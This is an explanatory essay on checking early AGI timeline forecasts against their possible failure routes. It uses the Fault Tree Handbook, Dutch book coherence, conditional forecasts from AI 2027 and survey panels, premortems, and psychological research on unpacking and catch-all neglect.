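# Checking an early-date forecast against the ways it could fail

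## What the check asks, with an example

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when some event will happen. In work on artificial intelligence, "timelines" mostly means forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most of the mental work people do. These forecasts vary widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power had central estimates in the 2030s at the start of 2026. The most recent large expert survey at that time had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform human workers at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to use the machines. Within a single year, the first median had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

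A forecast of a single year usually summarizes a spread of probability over many years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *broad timelines* (2026), reproduces the spread that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and he gives about a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. A headline probability is one point from such a spread, consisting of a deadline and the forecaster's stated probability that the event happens by then. Some people give high probabilities for near deadlines. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi challenges a debating partner, Abram, over a 60% probability of AGI by 2030.

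Whoever gives 60% to an event by some date also gives 40% to its not happening by then, and the 40% has contents. If the date passes without the event, something got in the way: the research stalled, say, or the money ran out. Each way in which the event could fail to happen by the deadline is a failure route, and one is enough. The blocking probability of a route is the probability that it both occurs and keeps the event from happening in time. The headline and the routes then stand in a fixed relation:

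P(event by date) = 1 − P(at least one route blocks it)

This holds because the two possibilities are opposites. The event misses its date exactly when at least one route blocks it, provided the list of routes is complete. If the list is incomplete, the right-hand side can come out too high because it leaves out some failures. Forecasters can complete the list on paper by adding a residual route for all the causes nobody has thought of, but they then have to estimate its probability. The words "at least one" make the statement a disjunction, an "or" statement that is true if any of its parts is true, so a future in which a war and a funding collapse would each have been enough to block the event counts as one failure, not two.

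The method has roots in engineering and in the theory of belief. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, such as the failure of a rocket engine, and works backwards to the faults that could produce it. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual for NASA, trace this analysis to American aerospace and missile programs of the early 1960s. They also report that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986 because a calculation early in the Apollo project had given a very low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. Six crews landed on the Moon and returned in the meantime, which is a reason for caution when a long list of possible failures produces a tiny chance of success. The nuclear industry took up such methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979,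 and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, set out the technique for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The theory of belief contributed the idea of coherence, a name that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave in 1937 to degrees of belief that no bettor could exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the underlying idea to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey.

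### The terms, on a drive to work

Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate failure with a person who drives to the office and wants to arrive by 8:30. Like a timeline forecast, this example has a deadline and several things that could cause the driver to miss it. The figures here are made up to explain the vocabulary. Suppose the driver is late on 20 mornings in 100.

Broken windshield wipers are among the mishaps in the handbook, and how much they matter depends on the weather. Suppose the wipers are broken on 4 mornings in 100, and on one of those four it rains and the driver arrives late because of them. The conditional probability that the wipers make the driver late, meaning the probability assuming they are broken, is 25%. Their blocking probability is 1%, because it counts only the mornings when the wipers are broken and make the driver late. Writing down 4% would be a mistake, because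 that is the probability that the wipers are broken, whether or not they delay the driver.

Two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. If the probability of a flat tire is 1% on mornings with a traffic jam and also 1% on mornings without one, flat tires are independent of jams. Rain and jams are probably not independent.

Events are exclusive if they cannot happen together, and the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The driver cannot arrive both between 8:30 and 8:45 and after 8:45, so if the first has a probability of 12% and the second 8%, the probability of being late is 20%. But a traffic jam and a flat tire can happen on the same morning, so adding their probabilities would count mornings with both twice.

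A list of causes is exhaustive if it leaves nothing out. If jams, tires, wipers and the other named mishaps account for 18 of the 20 late mornings in every 100, the list misses 2, and a 2% entry for all other causes would complete it. Engineers don't claim that such lists are complete. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the faults in a fault tree are "not exhaustive" and cover only those the analyst judges realistic.

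### Coherence

Coherence is a property of a set of probabilities, not of a single one. A set is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, so that one distribution could produce all of its members. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2029 and a 45% chance of not happening by then, the two probabilities are incoherent because they must add up to 100%.

De Finetti's test for this uses bets. Suppose the forecaster will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens in time, and 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells her both takes in $1.05 and pays out $1, whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets, placed at a person's own stated probabilities, that is certain to lose that person money. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the general form of de Finetti's theorem: forecasts for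 a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and that reading is the useful one for checking a forecast. An incoherent forecaster has described the same future in two ways that cannot both be right. The check shouldn't rely too heavily on the money she could lose because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would give her a sure gain.

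The slip is easy to see with only two numbers, but harder when the statements overlap. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models about the next day's return on various stocks. In most of their trials they asked each question in a separate session, so a model couldn't see its other answers. In one especially bad case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that the return would fall in a certain band, 38.33% for the adjacent band, and 81.67% for either. The bands are mutually exclusive, so the last figure should have been 78.33%, though none of the three looks wrong alone. In further trials, the models' answers were more incoherent when the questions had richer logical connections, which is some reason to expect inconsistency between a headline forecast and a list of failure routes elicited separately.

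A forecast can pass the test and still be bad. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. In their sample, more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some of the models may have been trained on prices from that period.

### Seven routes and a headline

The example from here on is an invented forecaster who gives a 60% probability to the claim that, by the end of 2029, AI can do nearly all remote work for what human workers cost. The claim resembles a real forecasting question. Ord shows three experts' distributions for the year in which AI systems could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. On another day, without mentioning the 60%, someone takes the invented forecaster through the things that could stop her claim from coming true in time and asks for a blocking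 probability for each.

| Failure route | Blocking probability |
|---|---|
| A capability that remote work requires is still missing | 25% |
| Training inputs, such as data or computing power, run short | 15% |
| Funding falls | 10% |
| A legal or voluntary slowdown | 15% |
| War or a supply shock | 7% |
| A lag between capability and use | 15% |
| Anything else | 10% |

Nothing in the table looks like the work of a pessimist. She thinks it three times as likely as not that no missing capability will block the event, and she is more relaxed about everything else. The last entry is her residual route, so on paper the list is exhaustive. The lag between capability and use may look like a detail, but the 69 years between the two medians in the expert survey suggest how long a lag some experts expect. (Whether it belongs on her list at all depends on what exactly the 60% is about.)

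The seven numbers add up to 97%. Her headline leaves 40% for failure of every kind.

Adding up her seven numbers can't show whether they fit with 60%, because her routes are not exclusive. A war could interrupt the supply of chips and scare off investors in the same month, and the sum would count that future more than once. In reliability work, this double counting is often harmless. Stamatelatos and colleagues observe that most failure probabilities in engineering are below 0.1, small enough for simple approximations to be accurate. Six of her seven are 10% or higher, so how much the routes overlap could matter a good deal.

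### Why early dates are exposed

This kind of check counts more heavily against a forecast for 2029 than against one for 2060, even if the list of routes to failure is the same. The event arrives on time only if none of the routes delays it past the deadline, and a near deadline leaves little time to recover from a setback. Suppose investors lose confidence in 2028 and return in 2030. That slump may well cause the event to miss a deadline at the end of 2029, but a 2060 deadline would leave three decades to make up the two-year delay. The slump is equally likely in both cases, but its blocking probability is higher for the earlier deadline.

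In the debate with Tsvi, Abram gives the natural reply that people trying to make AI more capable can fail at a problem and try again, and compares this to a game of whack-a-mole with infinite retries. That seems right about whether the problems eventually get solved, but a deadline limits the number of retries. Each one takes months or years, and only a few long ones fit between late 2026 and the end of 2029.

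*AI 2027* is a smaller example. A commenter under Ord's essay suggests that its story ran to 2027, although its authors' medians were later, because a concrete story leaves out delays that are individually unexpected. The commenter compares it to a project that takes four months when written out step by step, but for which an honest estimate is six. Nobody can name the particular delays that will fill the other two months, but it would be rash to plan without them. A forecaster who reaches an early date by imagining the steps in order has probably left out such delays.

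*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), an older and very sceptical forecast, multiplies the probabilities of a series of supposedly necessary steps. The same framework that gives under 1% by 2043 gives about 41% by 2100, largely because the extra decades leave more time to invent the core algorithms, suitable robot bodies and better chips. The forecasters describe the 41% as a rough guess, and multiplying many steps has its own dangers, so neither figure deserves much weight as a prediction. But the gap between them shows how strongly a forecast of this form depends on the time allowed.

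But more time helps only if people keep trying at about the same pace. Abram expects the yearly chance of success to drop sharply after 2030, because investment in computing cannot keep growing at its current rate for much longer without something extreme happening. If so, a setback that blocks the event in 2029 may delay it by much longer than the setback itself lasts.

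## Fixing the event, the deadline and the assumptions

The hypothetical forecaster gives a 60% probability that, by the end of 2029, AI can do nearly all remote work for the same cost as human workers. Nobody can compare that probability with a list of possible failures until she says what would count as a failure. One way to work this out is to imagine that each possible failure on her list has happened and ask whether her claim would then be false.

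Suppose that on the last day of 2029 one AI company has a system that can do the work of accountants, programmers and call-center staff, but uses it only in-house. Some readers would say the claim has come true because the system exists, while others would say it hasn't because no other employer can use it. Until the forecaster decides whether such a system counts, it's unclear whether the lag between capability and use, to which she gave 15%, is a way for her claim to fail.

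### What has to happen, and where

Here are three ways to finish her sentence, with what becomes of each under three possible setbacks.

| By the end of 2029 ... | The developer keeps the system in-house | The system costs twice what workers cost | Employers are slow to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| one company has AI that can do nearly all remote work | Still true | Still true | Still true |
| any employer can buy such AI and put it to work for what workers cost | False | False | Still true |
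| such AI is doing most remote work | False | Probably false | False |

If she means the first version, she should delete the lag from her list, which brings the total of her seven blocking probabilities to 82% instead of 97%. If she means the third, the lag stays, and 15% looks low beside the 69-year gap in the expert survey. Suppose she settles on the second, which is closest to her original words. Her 15% then covers the time between a system working in a laboratory and working in an ordinary office at an ordinary price, but not the years firms may need to reorganize around it.

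Published forecasts differ in the same way. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder" internally. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This definition sets a high standard for coding but doesn't require the system to do most other work. The system counts even if nobody outside the company sees it, so a delayed release can't prevent the event. Lifland and Jurkovic also moved their dates earlier to account for unreleased models, which they estimated would be about a week to six months ahead of released ones (80% interval).

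The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a far more demanding event. The institute asked a panel of AI experts and forecasters with strong records when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This event could fail to occur by a given date because a developer declines to sell its system, AI falls short in a single occupation, or the panel takes years to agree.

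Small changes of wording matter in surveys like this one. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes an earlier question that asked the same panel what percentage of panelists would choose a "rapid" scenario in 2030. A forecaster who is sure that 30 panelists in 100 will choose it should answer 30%, even if she thinks rapid progress has almost no chance. The institute's team corrected its description of the question but maintained that the major findings stood. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks about a yes-or-no outcome, whether more than half agree.

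Such differences are easy to miss when people compare forecasts under the single label "AGI". In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed a date in August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and one in October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Someone could quote either date as "Metaculus on AGI", though they are four years apart. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* has a table with a single "AGI timeline" column, which lists both the Metaculus community's 50% by 2033 and about 50% by 2030 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement about AI, and some may come from different definitions of AGI. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks several researchers' dates under one shared definition, concedes that the definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

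Even the same forecaster's dates can be hard to compare when the milestone changes. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. By December, in the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, his median was mid-2032 for an "automated coder". That is an easier milestone, because the system only has to be able to replace the company's coding staff, without the superhuman coder's thirtyfold numbers and speed. His timeline had therefore lengthened by more than the gap of about two years suggests. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for the automated coder to mid-2030, the same year he had given for the harder milestone in April 2025.

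It is tempting to convert between milestones by adding the typical time from one to the next. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains why this fails. His medians for the automated coder and for AI better than top experts at basically all cognitive tasks were about three years apart, yet his median for the time between the two was about 1.25 years. The cause is the long tails. Suppose each of two stages has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Each has a median of one year, but if the stages are independent, both are quick only 36% of the time, and the median for the pair is eleven years. (Lifland thinks his own stages are correlated, since an easy first one suggests an easy second, so the numbers here exaggerate the effect.)

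### The deadline

"By 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening before 2030 begins, and a 15% chance of happening during 2030 if it hasn't happened already, the chance that it happens before 2030 ends is 66%. That six-point difference is large enough that the forecast should state which deadline it uses.

Rounding dates to the year causes a similar problem. The summary of *Timelines Forecast* gives one of Lifland's model medians as "2028", but the appendix gives it as December 2028. His overall median is 2030, so the rounded date suggests a gap of two years when the actual gap could be little more than one.

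The AI Futures Project notes that a 2023 survey of AI researchers got very different answers when it asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when it asked for the year matching a given probability. The check requires a probability for a fixed date, so a forecaster who has only thought in median years should probably make a new estimate in that form.

### Forecasts that rest on an assumption

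Two people can give different probabilities for the same event and date without disagreeing if one of them is making a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only under a stated assumption, and the other isn't. This may be the most common reason timelines seem to conflict when they don't.

Lifland and Jurkovic stated their assumptions at the top. They assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. Within those limits they built two models. One extends the trend in how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time that people need for it. The other starts from the date when AI masters a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for the remaining gaps, such as working in very large codebases. They then gave "all-things-considered" forecasts, which also weigh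 influences outside the models. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch contributed a joint estimate. The medians, as of April 2025, were these:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-length model | 2027 | 2027 | None given |
| Research-tasks-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

All three all-things-considered medians are later than the models' medians. Lifland and Jurkovic mention geopolitics and macroeconomics among the outside influences. Lifland later explained his own gap more plainly, saying that the model might be wrong in ways he hadn't found. It was wrong, and in May 2025 he corrected it, mainly to allow better for diminishing returns in software research. The second model's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030, close to his own earlier estimate. The forecasters also found a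 coding error that had shifted that model's median by about nine months. Lifland had in effect left room for mistakes in the model, and these corrections showed that he was right to do so.

A reader in 2025 still couldn't tell whether Lifland's forecast of 2030 allowed for a government slowdown, because the heading excluded slowdowns but the last row of the table supposedly accounted for geopolitics. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, concedes that the project's supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this" and some were assuming the opposite. They decided to make future forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing at various levels of slowdown.

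In that update, Brendan Halstead, one of its three authors, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. The model's output was 70%, which he thought too confident, partly because of unknown unknowns. His co-author Kokotajlo mostly kept the model's dates, encouraged that three ways of setting it up gave similar answers, although all three admit they may have leaned towards their existing views when choosing the inputs. Halstead's percentage is the same as the invented forecaster's and his deadline is close to hers, but his event is full automation of coding at one company, while hers is automation of nearly all remote work at a price any employer can pay. His forecast also assumes full speed. Believing her number as well as his would therefore take much more optimism about AI than believing his alone.

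A forecast's assumptions affect which ways it could fail, as well as its probability. Anyone checking Halstead's 60% should leave out legal and voluntary slowdowns, because he has set them aside. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no supply disruption, but a shortage of money could still make their conditional forecast fail. Their second model includes a halving of the growth in computing power from 2029, because companies may be unable to keep raising their investment.

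The assumption needs to be defined as carefully as the event, because nobody can score the forecast without knowing whether the assumption held. For example, AI companies paused some training and held back some releases in 2026, and it isn't obvious whether a two-week pause breaks an assumption of no self-imposed slowdown.

### Removing the assumption

Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one takes two more numbers. Write E for the event happening by the deadline and S for the assumption, and read the upright bar as "given":

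P(E) = P(E|S) × P(S) + P(E|not S) × P(not S)

Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance if development goes at full speed and a 20% chance otherwise, and thinks full speed is 70% likely. The probability of full speed and the event is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the probability of the event without full speed is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The two cases are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add, and her unconditional probability is 41%. If she says 50% and a colleague says 41%, they may hold exactly the same view, because her figure assumes full speed and the colleague's may not.

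Forecasters often publish the first number and leave out the other two, but readers can still set limits on the unconditional figure. If the chance of full speed is 70%, that figure can't be below 35%, its value if any slowdown would prevent the event by the deadline. It also shouldn't be above 50%, unless slowing down makes the event more likely. For Halstead's 60%, the same 70% (an illustration, not anyone's estimate) would give a range from 42% to 60%. The bottom of such a range is usually too low, because a mild slowdown may delay the event by only a few months, and one that starts in late 2029 may come too late to matter.

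P(E|S) is the probability she would give on learning that no slowdown took place, which may differ from the output of a model that leaves slowdowns out. Governments are probably more likely to step in if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. If so, the futures without a slowdown include more than their share of disappointing progress, and P(E|S) should be somewhat lower than the model's output. It's hard to say how much lower, so the conversion is better treated as a check on a forecaster's reasoning than as precise arithmetic.

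The Forecasting Research Institute's survey has a different kind of condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts' median year, 2050, is conditional on that agreement. Here S is "agreement before 2100", and the second product is zero because agreement by 2050 is impossible without agreement before 2100. The unconditional chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, rather than the 50% that "median 2050" suggests. The panel's conditional 25% by 2039 becomes 20%, and its 75% by 2065 becomes 60%.

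The unconditional median must be later than 2050. For the overall probability to be 50%, the conditional probability has to be 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median is around 2057.

These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying one median by another, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose one panelist gives 90% to AGI before 2100 and, given that, 30% to AGI by 2050. A second gives 80% and 70%, and a third gives 60% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two numbers gives unconditional probabilities of 27%, 56% and 30%, whose median is 30%. An exact answer would require doing the multiplication for each person before taking the median. Sentinel, another group of forecasters,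 reports a "median of medians" of 2039 for superintelligence, conditional on no slowdown and no catastrophe, and converting that to an unconditional forecast requires the same caution.

Clarifying definitions and assumptions doesn't remove all disagreement. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is for AI that matches top experts, which is, if anything, a higher bar for ability than the panel's 90th-percentile professional. The panel also requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and a majority vote. These requirements could plausibly account for several years of difference, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of more than twenty years, so most of the gap looks like real disagreement about AI.

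The invented forecaster, when asked, says that her 60% is unconditional, so slowdowns and wars stay on her list. To let someone else check a forecast, a forecaster has to state:

- the event, including how good and how cheap the AI must be, and whether a system inside one company counts
- who or what settles whether it has happened
- the deadline, as a calendar day
- the probability, and whether it is a model's output or an overall judgment
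- any assumptions, worded so that people can later tell whether they held
- how likely those assumptions are, and the probability of the event if they fail

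## Listing the ways the event could miss the date

The invented forecaster has defined the event she gives a 60% chance: by the end of 2029, any employer can buy AI that does nearly all remote work and run it for what human workers cost. But someone else proposed her list of seven ways the event could miss that date, and she put numbers on them without asking whether they were the right seven or whether each would make the event late.

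How she makes the list affects the probabilities she assigns. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people judge failure more or less likely depending on which causes a list names and how finely it divides them. People tend to give too little probability to causes missing from the list and too much to a long list of striking causes.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and write down why. The forecaster imagines that it is January 1, 2030, and no employer can buy the AI she expected. She lists every explanation she can think of, without assigning probabilities yet. If several people take part, they should write separately before they talk, so that the first idea mentioned doesn't influence what everyone else writes.

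Asking "what could go wrong?" differs from a premortem because it allows the answer "not much", which people tend to favour when they think about their own plans. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to predict that they will finish a task sooner than they do, and sooner than they remember finishing similar tasks. One explanation is that they imagine how this particular task will unfold and neglect how long comparable ones took. A premortem only partly corrects this, because the forecaster is still imagining how events will unfold, but it does require them to include an obstacle.

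In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) collected examples of what experts had overlooked when they assessed technical risks. One was human error. Operators at Three Mile Island, who had inadequate training and a badly designed control room, repeatedly misdiagnosed what was wrong with the reactor. Another was how a system behaves as a whole. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. The forecaster can use both examples to look for obstacles that are easy to miss. Perhaps AI in 2029 can do each task in an accountant's job, but small errors build up as the work passes from one task to the next. Or perhaps careless employers give it too much freedom, an expensive accident follows, and developers withdraw the product.

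Imagining failure in detail can also make it feel more likely than it is. A forecaster who runs a premortem should therefore spend as long on the opposite exercise, in which she assumes the AI went on sale in time and explains how that happened.

### Would it really block the event?

A premortem can produce thirty notes, many of which describe bad news that wouldn't make the event late. The test for each note is whether the event could still happen on time if the note came true. Here are possible results for six notes.

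| Note from the premortem | Could the event still happen on time? | What to do with the note |
|---|---|---|
| There is a recession in 2027 | Yes, if developers have already raised the money they need | Reword: funding falls so far and so early that developers can't finish by the end of 2029 |
| AI can't keep track of a project that lasts for months | Probably not, since much remote work consists of such projects | Keep |
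| Developers run out of human-written text | Yes, if other training data work as well | Reword: data run short and nothing replaces them in time |
| Household robots are still clumsy | Yes, because remote work needs no robot | Delete |
| A government requires licenses for large models | Yes, if developers get them quickly | Reword: licensing delays the product past the deadline |
| Firms take years to reorganize around AI | Yes, because employers only have to be able to buy and use it | Delete |

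The test gives different results for different events. The very sceptical 2043 forecast included suitable robot bodies in its list of necessary steps. That may be right for AI that has to do physical work, but copying that step onto her list would be a mistake.

For many notes the honest answer is "perhaps". She should keep these and allow for the doubt when she estimates their blocking probabilities.

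She then needs to group the remaining notes. AI that loses track of long projects and AI that can't tell when it has made a mistake both belong under "a capability that remote work requires is still missing". Some notes overlap because one describes a cause and another describes its effect. If one note is about war interrupting the supply of chips and another is about developers being unable to get chips, she should either combine them or restrict the second to shortages with other causes, so that she doesn't count the same war twice.

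### The entry for everything else

Even a careful premortem leaves things out, which is why her list ends with "anything else". People tend to assign this kind of entry far too little probability.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief), each with more detailed causes under it, and a seventh branch for all other problems. Some participants saw the full diagram. Others saw one with three of the named branches missing, along with a warning that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Everyone then divided 100 starting failures among the branches they saw.

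Anyone who sees the shorter diagram should put the missing causes under "all other problems". If people who see the full diagram blame the starting system, ignition and mischief for 39 failures in 100, and other problems for 8, then "other" should rise to 47 when those three branches disappear. Slovic and colleagues give the results for college students and for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience:

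| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches missing | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The middle columns are based on answers from 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram. The mechanics did better than the students, but even they gave the catch-all less than half the share it should have received. Both groups were small. The experiment shows that people's answers depended on the diagram, but without a record of why real cars failed to start, it can't show which answers were closest to the truth.

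A second study by the same team is more directly relevant to headline probabilities. People who saw a shortened diagram also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. A forecaster who can think of only three things that might delay AI may likewise settle on a high headline probability because her list is short, and then take the short list as confirmation of that probability.

Later research supports the basic finding but leaves its cause less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect the catch-all: missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure what "all other" covers (ambiguity), or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility). Credibility would be less of a worry for a forecaster who made her own list, since she isn't trusting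 someone else's. Availability would be just as serious, because whatever kept a cause off her list will also keep it out of her mind when she estimates the catch-all.

Experience helps only if it includes finding out what earlier lists missed. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, a review of psychological research for engineers, Strigini (1996) argues that an expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably relying on memories of similar trees and what those trees typically left out. Engineers who have examined many pumps may have such memories, but nobody has seen a series of attempts to automate remote work, some on time and some late.

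The forecaster can therefore start from a record of other projects rather than from how complete her list feels. Each project needs a deadline and a list of risks that someone wrote down before the outcome, because people who look back on a failure tend to think they saw it coming. If 6 out of 40 projects missed their deadlines for a reason that wasn't on the list, a first estimate for the residual route is 15%.

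That count will mislead her if the other projects had much easier or harder deadlines than hers. She can allow for this by counting only the projects that were late. Suppose 30% of those were late for an unlisted reason, and her named routes together have a 35% chance of making the event late. If 35% is the other seven-tenths of the failures, the residual is 35 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 15%, and the total is 50%. (This assumes that she counts each late future under only one cause.)

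She assigns 10 of the 97 percentage points on her list to causes she hasn't named, or about one failure in ten. That seems low for a technology with no close precedent, although the record of ordinary software or engineering projects would be only a loose guide to the right figure.

### Overlapping or exclusive routes

The forecaster can let the routes on her list overlap, or she can count each future in which the event misses the date under only one cause, the first that would have been enough by itself. For example, if a war in March 2028 makes the deadline impossible to meet and investors then withdraw in November, she counts that future under the war.

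In 7 of 100 imagined futures, a war would be enough to make the event late, and in 10, a fall in funding would be enough. Four futures are in both groups, and the war comes first in three of them.

| | Counting every sufficient cause | Counting only the first |
|---|---|---|
| War | 7 | 6 |
| Fall in funding | 10 | 7 |
| Sum of the two | 17 | 13 |
| Futures in which the event is late | 13 | 13 |

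Counting only the first cause makes the entries exclusive, so she can compare their sum directly with the 40% that her headline forecast leaves. But it also makes each entry harder to judge. To estimate the 7 for funding, she has to think about how often a war would have come first. A missing capability is also hard to place in the sequence, because it doesn't happen on a particular date. She could instead ignore dates, list the causes in a fixed order, and assign each future to the first cause on the list that would be sufficient. The entries for individual causes would then depend on that order, but the total wouldn't.

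Overlapping routes are easier to think about one at a time, and a chip specialist can estimate the probability of one without having an opinion on investors. But combining the estimates requires some idea of how often the routes occur together. Overlapping routes are probably still the better choice for most forecasters.

Making the entries mutually exclusive doesn't guarantee that their estimated probabilities will add up to 100% or less. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but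 the averages add up to 164%.

### How splitting changes the total

The leading explanation of such results is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). It treats a probability judgment as an answer to a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. People weigh the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H against the evidence that comes to mind for its alternative A. If s stands for the strength of that evidence, or support, then

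judged probability of H = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose the forecaster first considers only two possibilities, on time and late, with support of 60 and 40, so she gives a 60% chance of on time. Someone then divides "late" into missing capabilities, falling funding, war and so on. This reminds her of some causes and makes others more prominent, and the support for "late" rises from 40 to 70. The same formula now gives 60 ÷ 130, or about 46%. She has received no new evidence about AI, only a more detailed description of being late. Psychologists call this division "unpacking".

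Redelmeier and colleagues found the effect among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others were given the same options plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while the second gave it and the three added diagnoses 69% in total. All the doctors knew that their answers had to add up to 100%, so the second group had less left for the other two diagnoses, and its average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. A forecaster who has to divide 100% between "on time" and a detailed list of failures may likewise give "on time" a lower probability.

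One objection to these experiments is that people take the question as a hint, because nobody would mention a disease without a reason to suspect it. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit couldn't hint at family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

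The problem disappears when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues told 149 medical students in Toronto about the heart attack patient, then asked half of them for the probability that he would survive his hospital stay and the other half for the probability that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The forecaster would probably also be consistent, answering 60% when asked about success one day and 40% when asked about failure on another. Her probabilities stop adding up to 100% only when she divides the failure into causes.

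But this also means that the psychology roughly predicts a gap between her headline and her list, even if her headline is sound. To reduce overconfidence, Redelmeier and colleagues suggest unpacking the alternatives to a favored possibility. This may well work, but the larger number isn't necessarily right. In the heart attack study, all four groups of experts gave their outcome a higher probability than its frequency in the medical literature.

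Research on the planning fallacy is also mixed. In an experiment recounted by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed the people they had to buy for gave longer estimates, which should often be more accurate because people usually underestimate such tasks. However, Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, ran two surveys of online workers and did not find that breaking down a to-do list reduced the fallacy. Carney (2023) reports in a conference poster that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, or due to chance rather than a lack of knowledge. Much of the uncertainty about AI comes from not knowing how hard the remaining problems are, so if the result holds up, unpacking may lengthen AI timelines less than it lengthens estimates for Christmas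 shopping.

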